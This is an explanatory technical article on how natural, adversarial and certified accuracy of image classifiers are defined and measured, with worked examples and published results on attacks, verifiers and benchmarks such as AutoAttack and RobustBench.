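# Natural, adversarial and certified accuracy: how each is measured and why they can disagree

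## What the three accuracies count

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. The usual way to grade a classifier is to run it on a test set of labelled pictures and count the right answers. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported a weakness that this count does not measure. A change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network misclassify a picture. Researchers call the changed picture a counterexample, or an adversarial example.

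Three percentages describe how well a classifier performs when someone may tamper with its inputs. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a particular attack, a program that searches for counterexamples, finds none. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that analyzes the network's arithmetic, proves that no counterexample exists.

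Researchers turned to proofs because new attacks broke many of the image classifiers built to withstand earlier ones. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, cite Carlini and Wagner, who defeated several defences by writing a separate attack objective for each, and Athalye and colleagues, who got past defences that only obscured the gradients an attack follows. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call this cycle a cat-and-mouse game and see certification as the way out. An attack is a heuristic search, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness, while a correct proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

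### The perturbation ball and the margin

All of this needs an agreed limit on the tampering. The usual limit is a perturbation ball of radius ε around the original input x:

B(x) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j }

For a colour picture with 256 levels per channel and ε = 2/255, every colour value of every pixel may change by up to two levels at the same time. The set of pictures this allows is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms limit the combined size of the changes instead. Tjeng and colleagues also require x′ to be a valid input, so a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1 must stay in that range even if a change within ε would take it outside.

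Write s(x, i) for the score that the network gives class i on input x. The network predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin is

m(x, y) = s(x, y) − the highest s(x, i) among the other classes i

Suppose a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and less for everything else. Its margin is 0.5. If some x′ in the ball scores 3.9 for "cat" and 4.0 for "dog", the margin there is −0.1 and x′ is a counterexample. A margin of zero is a tie. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) requires a strictly positive margin, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows zero. The formulas below count a tie as a failure.

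What decides whether an input is robust is the worst margin anywhere in the ball:

m*(x, y) = the minimum of m(x′, y) over all x′ in B(x)

Computing m* exactly is NP-hard for the usual networks, so in practice people bound it from above and below. An attack evaluates the margin at particular points in the ball, and each of these margins is an upper bound on m*. A verifier computes a provable lower bound, L(x, y).

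### Four shares of one test set

Take a test set of labelled inputs (x, y). The definitions are then:

- natural accuracy: the share with m(x, y) > 0
- adversarial accuracy: the share with m(x, y) > 0 for which the attack finds no x′ in B(x) with m(x′, y) ≤ 0
- true robust accuracy: the share with m*(x, y) > 0
- certified accuracy: the share for which the verifier proves L(x, y) > 0

True robust accuracy, the quantity researchers want to know, depends only on the network, the test set and the perturbation ball. Adversarial accuracy also depends on the attack, and certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit, so either figure is hard to interpret unless the paper names the attack or verifier used.

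The four shares always come in the same order:

certified ≤ true robust ≤ adversarial ≤ natural

For any input, if L > 0, then m* > 0, because L never exceeds m*. Every certified input is therefore robust. If m* > 0, every point of the ball has a positive margin, including x itself and any point the attack tries. The network therefore classifies x correctly and the attack fails, so every robust input counts towards adversarial accuracy. By definition, adversarial accuracy counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly without an attack, so these inputs also count towards natural accuracy.

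### A hundred images

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly. An attack finds counterexamples for 12 of the 80, and a verifier proves 60 robust. Natural accuracy is 80%, adversarial accuracy 68% and certified accuracy 60%. The other eight images are undecided, because the attack found no counterexamples for them and the verifier did not prove them robust. True robust accuracy is therefore from 60% to 68%, depending on how many of the eight have counterexamples.

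Stronger attacks and longer verifier runs can narrow that range without changing the network. If an attack breaks three of the eight undecided images and a verifier proves four of the others robust, the range shrinks to 64–65%, with one image still undecided. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, describe the same bounds for a whole population of inputs, where attacks overestimate the expected robustness and verifiers underestimate it.

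The range between certified and adversarial accuracy can close completely. Tjeng and colleagues closed it for a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at ε = 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Natural accuracy was 98.11%, and accuracy under a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), was 95.89%. Their verifier found either a proof of robustness or a counterexample for every test image, which put the true robust accuracy at 95.62%. PGD had missed counterexamples for 0.27% of the images.

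Most arithmetic mistakes with these accuracies come from using the wrong denominator. All three are shares of the full 100 images, so certified accuracy is 60%, even though the verifier proved robustness for 75% of the images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rates are even easier to get wrong. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives the upper bound on true robust accuracy as one minus the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds. With true labels, this yields 68% only if the 20 images that the network misclassifies before any attack also count as successes. Using 12 out of 100 or 12 out of 80 as the success rate gives 88% or 85%, both above the natural accuracy of 80%.

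### When the order can fail

The inequality is a theorem, so a reported certified accuracy above the adversarial accuracy means that somebody has broken one of its conditions.

The attack and the verifier must run on the same network and the same inputs. Verification is slow, so researchers may be tempted to run it on only part of the test set. If the verifier in the example runs on only the first 50 images and certifies 36 of them, the certified accuracy is 72%, which is higher than the adversarial accuracy of 68% on all 100 images. This can happen even though the proofs are correct, because the two percentages describe different sets of images.

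The ball must match too, although the verifier's ball can safely be larger than the attack's. A proof for a larger ball also covers the smaller ball inside it, and a counterexample in the smaller ball is also a counterexample in the larger one. For instance, a verifier that ignores the legal pixel range does unnecessary work and may certify fewer inputs, but its proofs are still valid. An attack that ignores the range can return images outside the agreed ball, which must not count as counterexamples.

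A counterexample is valid if it lies in the ball and the network gives a wrong class when run on it. Invalid counterexamples lower adversarial accuracy, possibly below the true value. Missed counterexamples only leave it too high, which the inequality allows. The inequality also requires the verifier to be sound. If any image is among both the 60 proved and the 12 broken, either its proof or its counterexample is wrong, so the two lists are worth comparing before publication.

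The test must also include the correct label. Mangal et al. and Szász et al. both define local robustness as an unchanged prediction, so a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust by their definition. Suppose the verifier in the example could also prove that five of the 20 misclassified images keep their wrong class throughout the ball. Then 65 predictions would be provably unchanged, but certified accuracy would still be 60%. Zhang and Sun avoid this problem by defining robustness relative to the true label.

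### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input for which a counterexample exists. Soundness makes certified accuracy a lower bound, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier uses less computation to find a looser L, which can be negative even when m* is positive. Maleki and Adibi show this with a digit 8 tested against the rival class 2. They ran two verifiers on the same input and network. The looser one guaranteed only that the 2 never leads by more than 0.0355, which leaves open whether the 8 always stays ahead. The tighter one guaranteed that the 8 stays ahead by at least 0.1793.

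Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one under a time limit. They stopped theirs after 1,200 seconds per input. The eight undecided images in the example could therefore come from a loose bound or from a time limit that was too short.

A verifier that is complete but not sound guarantees little. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it answers "true" for every robust input. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete by this definition, because a robust input has none. It is still unsound because it can miss counterexamples, and adversarial accuracy counts its "robust" verdicts. An attack that never missed an existing counterexample would also be sound, and Li, Xie and Li (2020) observe in *SoK* that it would amount to a complete verifier.

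Their survey also covers probabilistic verifiers, such as those for smoothed classifiers, whose certificates have a small stated probability of being wrong. For these verifiers, certified accuracy is a lower bound only up to that probability.

Different papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways. Li and colleagues count a correctly certified robust input as a true positive, so a sound deterministic verifier has no false positives and a complete one has no false negatives. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey written from a formal verification perspective, a false negative is a missed violation, so soundness rules out false negatives.

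### Adversarial and certified training

Networks that get no special training usually do very badly under attack, so most networks in this literature come from one of two training methods or a mixture of them. Both aim to reduce the worst-case loss, which is the highest value that the training penalty takes anywhere in the ball. Nobody can compute it cheaply, for the same reason that nobody can compute m* cheaply. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, place the two methods on either side of it:

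loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound from a verifier

Adversarial training runs an attack on each training input and updates the network on the result, so it lowers the loss on the attacked inputs, which is an underestimate of the worst-case loss. The resulting networks tend to hold up well against attacks, but their robustness is hard to verify.

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound usually comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds on the values at each layer of the network. Networks trained this way are much easier to certify but usually less accurate on unperturbed inputs. The best current methods blend the IBP loss with the loss on adversarial examples, and the blend is generally not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier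 checks the network after training.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports all three accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 2/255. A network trained adversarially with PGD had 88.67% natural and 72.41% adversarial accuracy. The paper puts its certified accuracy at about zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network trained with MTL-IBP, which blends adversarial and certified training, had 78.82% natural, 67.69% adversarial and 64.41% certified accuracy. The PGD network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from roughly zero to 72%, while the range for the MTL-IBP network is only about three points wide.

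### Other names for the same numbers

Some names stand for different quantities in different papers, which can mislead readers. Other differences in naming are harmless, as when *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses "clean" and "natural" accuracy for the same thing.

| Name in the paper | Where | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| standard accuracy | Melis and colleagues | natural accuracy |
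| clean accuracy | Kaulen and colleagues | natural accuracy |
| empirical robust accuracy | Mangal and colleagues | adversarial accuracy, with the best attack available |
| empirical robust accuracy, later just robust accuracy | Maleki and Adibi | certified accuracy |
| certified robust accuracy | Zhang and Sun | certified accuracy |
| adversarial accuracy | Tjeng and colleagues | true robust accuracy, which they determine with a complete verifier |
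| adversarial accuracy | Mao and colleagues | true robust accuracy in the wording of the definition, adversarial accuracy in the measurement |

"Empirical robust accuracy" is the most misleading of these terms, since Mangal and colleagues use it for an upper bound on true robust accuracy and Maleki and Adibi use it for a lower bound. "Adversarial accuracy" can also mislead, though less seriously. A reader who assumes that the 95.62% reported by Tjeng and colleagues came from an attack will underestimate the strength of the result, because every image counted in that figure is backed by a proof. The name alone is not enough to tell in such cases, so it is safer to check which program produced the number.

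Some papers report error, which is one minus accuracy, and this reverses the order of the three figures. In the hundred-image example, the natural error is 20%, the adversarial error is 32% and the certified error is 40%. The adversarial error is a lower bound on the true robust error, and the certified error is an upper bound.

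## Fixing the test conditions and measuring natural accuracy

Before measuring any of the three accuracies, researchers have to choose what the attacker may change, which images to test, and exactly which network to test them on, because the results depend on these choices. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the assumptions about the attacker a threat model, and ask researchers to state it precisely and justify the size of the ball. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since a large enough change defeats any classifier.

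### Norm, radius and pixel scale

A radius means little unless its norm is also stated. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give 8/255 as the standard radius in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in ℓ2, and use 12 in ℓ1. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are larger because each limits the combined change to all 3,072 colour values in an image.

The radius also needs a pixel scale. Many programs normalize pictures before passing them to the network, by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Mao and colleagues do this for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 2/255 on the original scale becomes 8/255 after normalization. Applying 2/255 to the normalized values by mistake tests a ball with a quarter of the intended radius, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The simplest protection is to make normalization the first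 layer of the network, so that the attack and the verifier both work on pixels from 0 to 1.

Keeping changed pixels between 0 and 1 is easy in the ℓ∞ norm, where an attack can clip each value to its allowed interval. In ℓ1 the order of operations matters, and Croce and Hein found that earlier PGD attacks handled it badly by moving a candidate to the nearest point of the ℓ1 ball and then clipping its pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

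In a picture with two pixels, at 0.8 and 0.5, an attack's step would raise the pixels by 1.0 and 0.3, but the ℓ1 budget is 0.5. Moving to the nearest point in the ℓ1 ball puts the whole budget on the first pixel, which rises to 1.3. Clipping then lowers it to 1.0, so the attack uses only 0.2 of its 0.5 budget. Moving directly to the nearest point that satisfies both limits raises the pixels by 0.2 and 0.3, which uses the full budget. Using an attack with this correction and some other improvements, Croce and Hein showed that earlier papers had overestimated ℓ1 robustness.

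### When the radius is too large for the label

A robustness test scores every picture in the ball against the original image's label, which makes sense only while that label still fits. Some labels stop fitting at ℓ∞ radii well below 0.5. At 0.5, the test no longer works at all, because a uniformly grey picture lies in the ball of every test image and a classifier can give it only one class.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested on MNIST whether changes within the ball of radius ε can alter the digit people see. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within the ball. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a label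 counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Labels changed for 21% of the automatic images and 26% of the handmade ones at ε = 0.3, and for 37% and 88% at ε = 0.4.

They then tried a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatic pictures, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade pictures. The proof was correct, because the network kept its answer throughout the ball, even where the picture had become a different digit.

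MNIST at ε = 0.3 is still a standard benchmark. If an attacker can change the human label of about 21% of the digits at this radius, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a true robust accuracy of at most about 79%. Mao and colleagues report certified accuracies of almost 94%, so some of those certificates must cover pictures that people would label differently.

The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 causes a milder version of the same problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They gave three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Based on the answers, they classed 727 pictures as invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. Excluding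 these raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%. The panel was small and the pictures came from attacks on a single network, so 727 is a rough figure.

Larger radii are harder to justify because the changes can alter how people label a picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and another case in which a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain. Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat 16/255 on CIFAR-10 as a mixed case, in which people give some changed pictures a new label and others the original one.

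An attack can visibly alter a picture without changing its true label, as when a picture of a cat becomes grainy. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognized more than 80% of attacked pictures as altered at a radius of 8/255. The right radius also varies with the dataset. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most of its datasets but only 3/255 for the greyscale images of TissueMNIST, partly to avoid changing their true labels. Anyone proposing a new radius should first have people label a sample of pictures attacked at that radius.

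### One frozen network and one list of images

All three accuracies must come from the same saved weights. Training can produce more than one set of weights, such as those from the last step and an average over many steps, and it is easy to attack one set and verify the other. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the exact model they evaluated, since results on a different model may not match.

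A batch normalization layer shifts and scales its inputs using a mean and a variance, which come from the current batch of images during training but should be stored constants during testing. If someone leaves the network in training mode during testing, its prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, even though its weights are fixed. The margin m(x, y) is then no longer a function of x and y alone.

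Mao and colleagues found a related fault in published training code. The attack used stored statistics while the natural loss used those of the current batch, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. For testing, they replaced the usual running averages, which lag behind the true values, with statistics of the whole population. Anyone who does this should compute the statistics once, before the first measurement, and keep them fixed.

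The set of test images should also be fixed before any results are seen. Natural accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes little time to compute, but there may be time to verify only 1,000. It is best to draw those 1,000 at random and report all three accuracies on them, along with natural accuracy on the full set. If the two natural accuracies differ much, the subset is unusually easy or hard. None of the test images should have been used to tune the training.

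### Natural accuracy and the denominator

Once the test conditions are fixed, natural accuracy is easy to measure because it takes only one run of the network per image. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of natural accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are unlikely and would do little harm. Robust training usually causes some loss. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a network with ordinary training classified 91.27% of CIFAR-10 correctly, against 54.28% for an MTL-IBP network trained for ε = 8/255. If a classifier may refuse to answer, the test also needs a rule for counting refusals on unaltered images.

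In the hundred-image example, dividing by the 80 correctly classified images instead of all 100 turns 68% into 85% and 60% into 75%. The smaller denominator has a legitimate use in attack success rates. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) computes success rates over the correctly classified images and adversarial accuracy over all images. One formula connects them:

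adversarial accuracy = natural accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, this is 0.80 × (1 − 12/80) = 0.68.

Dividing by the number of correctly classified images is a poor way to compare networks, because each network has its own denominator. Images that a network misclassifies are left out, so they don't lower its score. This can reverse a ranking, as in Mao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Their IBP network had 67.49% natural and 55.99% certified accuracy, and their MTL-IBP network had 78.82% and 64.41%. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 8.4 points higher over the whole test set, but as a share of correctly classified images, IBP leads by 83.0% to 81.7%.

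### Sampling error and paired comparison

A test set is only a sample of the pictures that a classifier might meet. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for language-model tests, and the same formula works for any score that is either right or wrong. For an accuracy p on n independently drawn images:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

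At 64% accuracy, the interval is about ±9.4 points on 100 images, ±3.0 on 1,000 and ±0.9 on 10,000. This uncertainty is separate from the uncertainty about undecided images. In the example, further attacks and verification narrowed the range for the true robust accuracy to 64–65%, but only on those 100 images. For new images of the same kind, an accuracy of roughly 55% to 74% is plausible.

Comparing two networks on the same images requires a different calculation. Suppose a verifier certifies 640 of 1,000 images for network A and 620 for network B. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. The difference would then be 2.0 ± 4.2 points (95% interval), which could easily be chance.

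Now compare them image by image. Suppose the verifier certifies 600 images for both networks, 40 for A only and 20 for B only. Only those last 60 images separate the two networks. Write a and b for the two shares, here 0.04 and 0.02:

standard error of the difference = √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

The difference is now 2.0 ± 1.5 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The paired calculation needs no extra tests, but it needs each model's result on every image, which is a good reason to publish those results.

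How much it helps depends on how often the networks succeed on the same images. Image classifiers overlap a lot. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) compared pairs of ImageNet models and found that the less accurate model was right and the better one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and on fewer than 5% for most pairs. Certificates also overlap. Mao and colleagues verified six CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 and certified 4,311 of the 10,000 images for all six, compared with the 507 expected if the certificates had been independent.

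A paired comparison still covers two particular networks, and retraining with another random seed produces different ones. MTL-IBP and STAPS both combine attacks with interval bounds. In Mao and colleagues' main results at this radius, MTL-IBP leads STAPS by 0.20 points of certified accuracy, but averaged over three seeds, the lead is 0.04 points.

### What one ball leaves out

A certificate covers only the pictures inside its ball, and ordinary changes can easily move a picture outside it. For example, brightening a whole picture by 0.1 moves every pixel by 25.5/255, more than twelve times a radius of 2/255.

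Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10-C, a similar set of corrupted photographs. None of the networks had been trained on these corruptions. Certified training greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and reduced it on others. On MNIST-C, it did better than adversarial training on digits reduced to their edges but worse on digits with an added stripe. Both methods failed on brightness. On CIFAR-10-C, both helped with blur, noise and pixelation but did worse than ordinary training on brightness and contrast. The ranking by certified accuracy did not match the ranking on corrupted images, so certified accuracy is a poor guide to which network will perform best in bad lighting or with a dirty lens.

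But their score divides accuracy on corrupted images by natural accuracy, so it can favor a network that classifies fewer corrupted images correctly. A network that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.90, while one that falls from 80% to 64% scores 0.80. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, avoids this by averaging plain accuracy over the types and severities of corruption.

Even a small change can lie outside the ball if it is small in a different norm. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about sixteen times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured the consequences on CIFAR-10. Their union accuracy counts an image only if the network is certifiably robust in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls at once. The table gives percentages of test images:

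| Training | Natural | Certified, ℓ∞ (8/255) | Certified, ℓ2 (0.5) | Certified, ℓ1 (1.0) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

CURE is a family of training methods for several norms. CURE-Scratch trains on the larger of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ losses and adds a term that pulls the bounds for the two norms closer together. CURE-Finetune starts from a network already trained for ℓ∞. It has the highest union accuracy in the table, but its natural accuracy is more than 11 points below that of the ℓ∞ network.

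The benefit depends heavily on the radii. At 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.25 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1, the network trained only for ℓ∞ had a union accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 61.2% for CURE-Scratch. Training for all three norms also gives limited protection against other kinds of change. When Jiang and colleagues let an attacker alter a patch of 2 × 2 pixels on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 0.0% for the ℓ∞ network and 10.1% for CURE-Scratch.

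## Measuring adversarial accuracy with attacks

Adversarial accuracy depends on the strength of the attack, so researchers usually assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because a defender cannot expect a method to stay secret. With the weights, a program can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the picture, which shows how the loss would change if any one colour value rose slightly. Most strong attacks use this gradient to search for changes that make the network misclassify the picture.

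### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a picture x with label y, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε and a step size α, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there. Raise each colour value by α if its gradient is positive and lower it by α if its gradient is negative.
3. Project the result back into the ball, by moving any value outside its allowed interval to the nearest end.
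4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network misclassifies the picture or the steps run out.
5. If the network still classifies the picture correctly, restart from another random point.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update for any norm. For ℓ∞ it is:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Suppose a colour value is originally 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. If the attack has already raised it to 107 and the gradient is still positive, the next step raises it to 109 and the projection reduces it to 108. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack follows the gradient upward to increase the loss.

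The number of steps matters most when it is very small. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original picture. Networks trained on single-step attacks can keep resisting those attacks while their accuracy under PGD falls to about 0%, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Someone who tested such a network only with its training attack would report it as robust. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) studies ways to prevent this failure.

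Taking many steps doesn't make up for a bad step size. Steps that are too large overshoot, and very small ones stay near the starting point. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so "1,000-step PGD" may be no stronger than a much shorter run. Restarts help when the result depends on the starting point.

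The choice of loss can matter more than either. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks with several versions of PGD. The best fixed-step version reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and to 50.42% when it lowered the margin directly.

Cross-entropy can fail because its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, so the counterexamples also stay the same. But for the earlier picture, which scored 4.1 for "cat" and 3.6 for "dog", the probability of "dog" drops to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and PGD cannot move.

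Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. For a correctly classified picture, it is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the third-highest score in the example is 2.1, the loss is −0.5/2.0 = −0.25 before and after the multiplication.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has fixed settings so that nobody needs to tune it for each network:

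- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts at 2ε and halves the step when fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss has stalled. It then continues from the best point so far.
- APGD-T runs the same search on a version of the DLR loss that aims for a particular wrong class. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture.
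- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that turns the prediction into a chosen wrong class. It succeeds if that change fits within the ball.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 runs of the network per picture.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, since a single counterexample shows that it is not robust. In the hundred-image example, the first attack broke 12 of the 80 correctly classified images. Suppose a second attack breaks nine, including six of those 12. Separately, the attacks give accuracies of 68% and 71%, but together they break 15 images, so the adversarial accuracy is 65%. Averaging the two results would give 69.5%, a worse estimate than the 68% from the first attack alone.

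The next table shows why the mixture is useful. It gives Croce and Hein's results, as percentages of test images, for four CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of about 8/255. The first network had ordinary PGD adversarial training, and the other three used newer defences.

| Defence | Natural | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
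| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same accuracy on the first network. On the second, the cross-entropy attack is almost useless because the gradient vanishes, as in the cat example. FAB-T finds no adversarial examples on the last network, where Square Attack does best. Across all the paper's tests, APGD-T was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best.

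Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and more than 30 points for eight. Those 13 are only about a quarter of the networks, although *Auto-ART* (2026) puts the overestimate above 10 points "in most cases". For the one exception, the original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts and got 52.81%, against AutoAttack's 52.84%.

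### Why the result is an upper bound

Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because attacks examine only a tiny part of the ball and can miss counterexamples. Even with colours restricted to whole levels, a CIFAR-10 ball of radius 8/255 can contain 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with nearly 3,800 digits, and AutoAttack examines several thousand of them.

Adding an attack can lower adversarial accuracy but never raise it. A network that researchers have attacked harder may therefore look worse than one they have barely tested.

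A good attack can still come close to the true value. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for certification, whose original paper reported 96.38% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and a verifier had already proved a lower bound of 93.32%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between those last two figures, which are 0.64 points apart, and the original figure was too high. Most adversarially trained networks have no useful lower bound, so an overestimate can go unnoticed until someone finds a better attack.

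### Gradients that lead nowhere

The largest overestimates have come from masked gradients, which give an attack no useful direction even though counterexamples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask gradients. The defence may contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. Or it may run the picture through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous.

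They found a way around each. For an operation without a usable derivative, they ran the real network forwards but substituted a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient, a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For instance, if a defence removes noise from a picture but otherwise barely changes it, the attack can compute the gradient as if that stage returned its input unchanged. Against randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, as attacks on smoothed classifiers also do. For long computations, they rewrote the problem in other variables so that the gradient stayed usable.

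Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Accuracy under the new attacks was 0% for four of the seven, 5% and 9% for two others, and 55% for the last. PGD adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, still had 47% accuracy.

After that, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to design attacks against it. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of them tested this way, and still broke every one. Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence and did not adapt it to the new one.

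One of the thirteen defences was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which values survive, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture at each step, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

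An attack can fail even when the gradients are fine, because it optimises the wrong objective. Another of the thirteen defences added noise to each picture and rejected it if the scores changed suspiciously. It detected PGD's counterexamples because PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for pictures whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even after noise, which reduced the detection rate from a claimed 71.4% to zero. They conclude that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

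### RobustBench and its leading results

*RobustBench* makes attack results easier to compare by fixing most of the choices. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, at ℓ∞ radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. They exclude networks that have zero gradients, use randomness or solve an optimization problem for each prediction, because no standard attack works reliably on these. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, the result goes into a separate column for the best known robust accuracy.

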